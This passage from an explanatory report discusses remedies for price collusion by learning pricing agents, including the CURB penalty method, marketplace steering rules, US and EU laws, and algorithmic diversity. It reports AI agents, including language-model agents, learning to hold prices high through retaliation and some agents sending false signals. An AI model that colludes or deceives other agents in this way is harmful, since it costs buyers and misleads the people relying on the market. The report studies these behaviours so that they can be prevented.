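Idowu and colleagues propose adding leniency, which rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. In the European truck cartel case, leniency saved the manufacturer MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion. Under the proposal, a platform could grant immunity to the first agent that abandons a collusive pattern and hands over its logs. This is easiest to apply when there is an agreement to report, because two agents that drifted towards high prices separately may have nothing to confess.

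### A penalty inside the learning rule

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, present a method called CURB, which changes how pricing agents learn. It targets the threat of punishment that often keeps collusive prices high. CURB compares how an agent prices after its rival has undercut with how it prices otherwise, and subtracts a penalty from its reward:

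penalty = λ × ½ Σ |P(price after an undercut) − P(price otherwise)|.

The sum covers all possible prices, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent chooses between a high and a low price, and charges the high price 90% of the time normally but only 10% of the time after an undercut. The sum is 0.8 + 0.8, so the penalty is 0.8λ a round. In the two-seller market used in the experiments, each seller gains about 0.11 a round from full collusion. With a λ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.08, which is less than the gain. With a λ of 0.2, it is 0.16, which is more. The experiments fit this rough calculation, since a λ of 0.1 reduced collusion only partly and a λ of 0.2 nearly eliminated it.

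Sivachandran and Paleja prove that with two players and a large enough λ, Q-learning cannot settle on an equilibrium that relies on punishment. Both agents could still settle on a high price while ignoring each other, so CURB also feeds each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts and the rival does not retaliate. No proof covers this second part, but in the experiments the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. Together, with λ at 0.2, they lowered the collusion index from 0.88 to 0.003. The full method also worked with three sellers, given a stronger penalty, and with agents that used neural networks.

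Every seller in these experiments used CURB. In a real market, each firm would have to build it into its own software and give up the profits of collusion, so few would do so voluntarily. A regulator could require it, but would then have to inspect how firms train their agents. The method also cannot be applied directly to a language model that a firm rents from a provider, because the firm does not control how the model is trained.

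CURB can also penalise honest behaviour. It treats any price below the recent median as an undercut, so it may penalise a seller that matches a rival's discount to compete. Among turbines, it would weaken the retaliation that protects useful cooperation. It is also not designed for high prices that sellers sustain without threats.

A marketplace can act against collusion without access to the sellers' software. Sivachandran and Paleja also tested two rules under which a marketplace steers buyers towards sellers with lower prices. Agents trained under these rules had collusion indices of only 0.07 and 0.04 when they later competed without the rules.

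### Laws on pricing software and AI models

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms, as Lee notes, and it is unclear whether two agents that learn to keep prices high have made one. Prosecutors have an easier case when competitors share software. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that its pricing software helped landlords coordinate rent increases. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the company's use of competitors' current non-public data. Landlords who let such software set their rents resemble the players in *CoopEval* who delegate to a mediator, but the landlords' cooperation comes at their tenants' expense.

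A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers pricing methods that two or more people share and that rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt its prices. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords. Because these laws address shared software, they probably would not cover sellers who independently deploy different agents, although such agents can also collude.

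The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind many agents. It lets the European Commission demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model and request access to it, including to its source code. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them, including with adversarial inputs. These powers concern the model, but a pricing agent's behaviour also depends on the prompt, data and memory that a seller gives it. Ordinary retail pricing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Neither the AI Act nor these American laws expressly require developers to test their agents with other developers' agents.

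Any law that applied to independent agents would also have to specify who is liable. Lee points out that the seller whose agent raises the price may gain the least from the increase. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek agents, a rule against leading price increases would penalise the owners of the Gemini agents, while a rule against excessive profits would penalise the owners of the DeepSeek agents, which only followed the increases.

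### Promoting different algorithms

Regulators could also promote algorithmic diversity, for example by discouraging competing sellers from using the same software. This could stop a single vendor from coordinating its customers, and it reduces the risk that one flaw affects every agent at once. Diversity is a much less reliable way to lower prices. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, when no rule was in force, market division averaged 3.2 for mixed pairs and 3.0 for identical pairs.

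Lee's results clearly support diversity only in the market with all four models, where collusion fell by almost the same amount in both batches of runs. Buyers in the markets that combined Gemini and Claude were no better off than under a joint monopoly, yet these markets would have satisfied a rule that only required two vendors.

Diversity can do harm where society wants agents to cooperate. Separately trained agents may lack the conventions they need to work together, so requiring turbine owners to use different software could reduce the farm's output. A common standard for signals would let owners choose different software while their agents still understood one another. It would not prevent agents from sending false signals, as the agents that falsely signalled discontent did.
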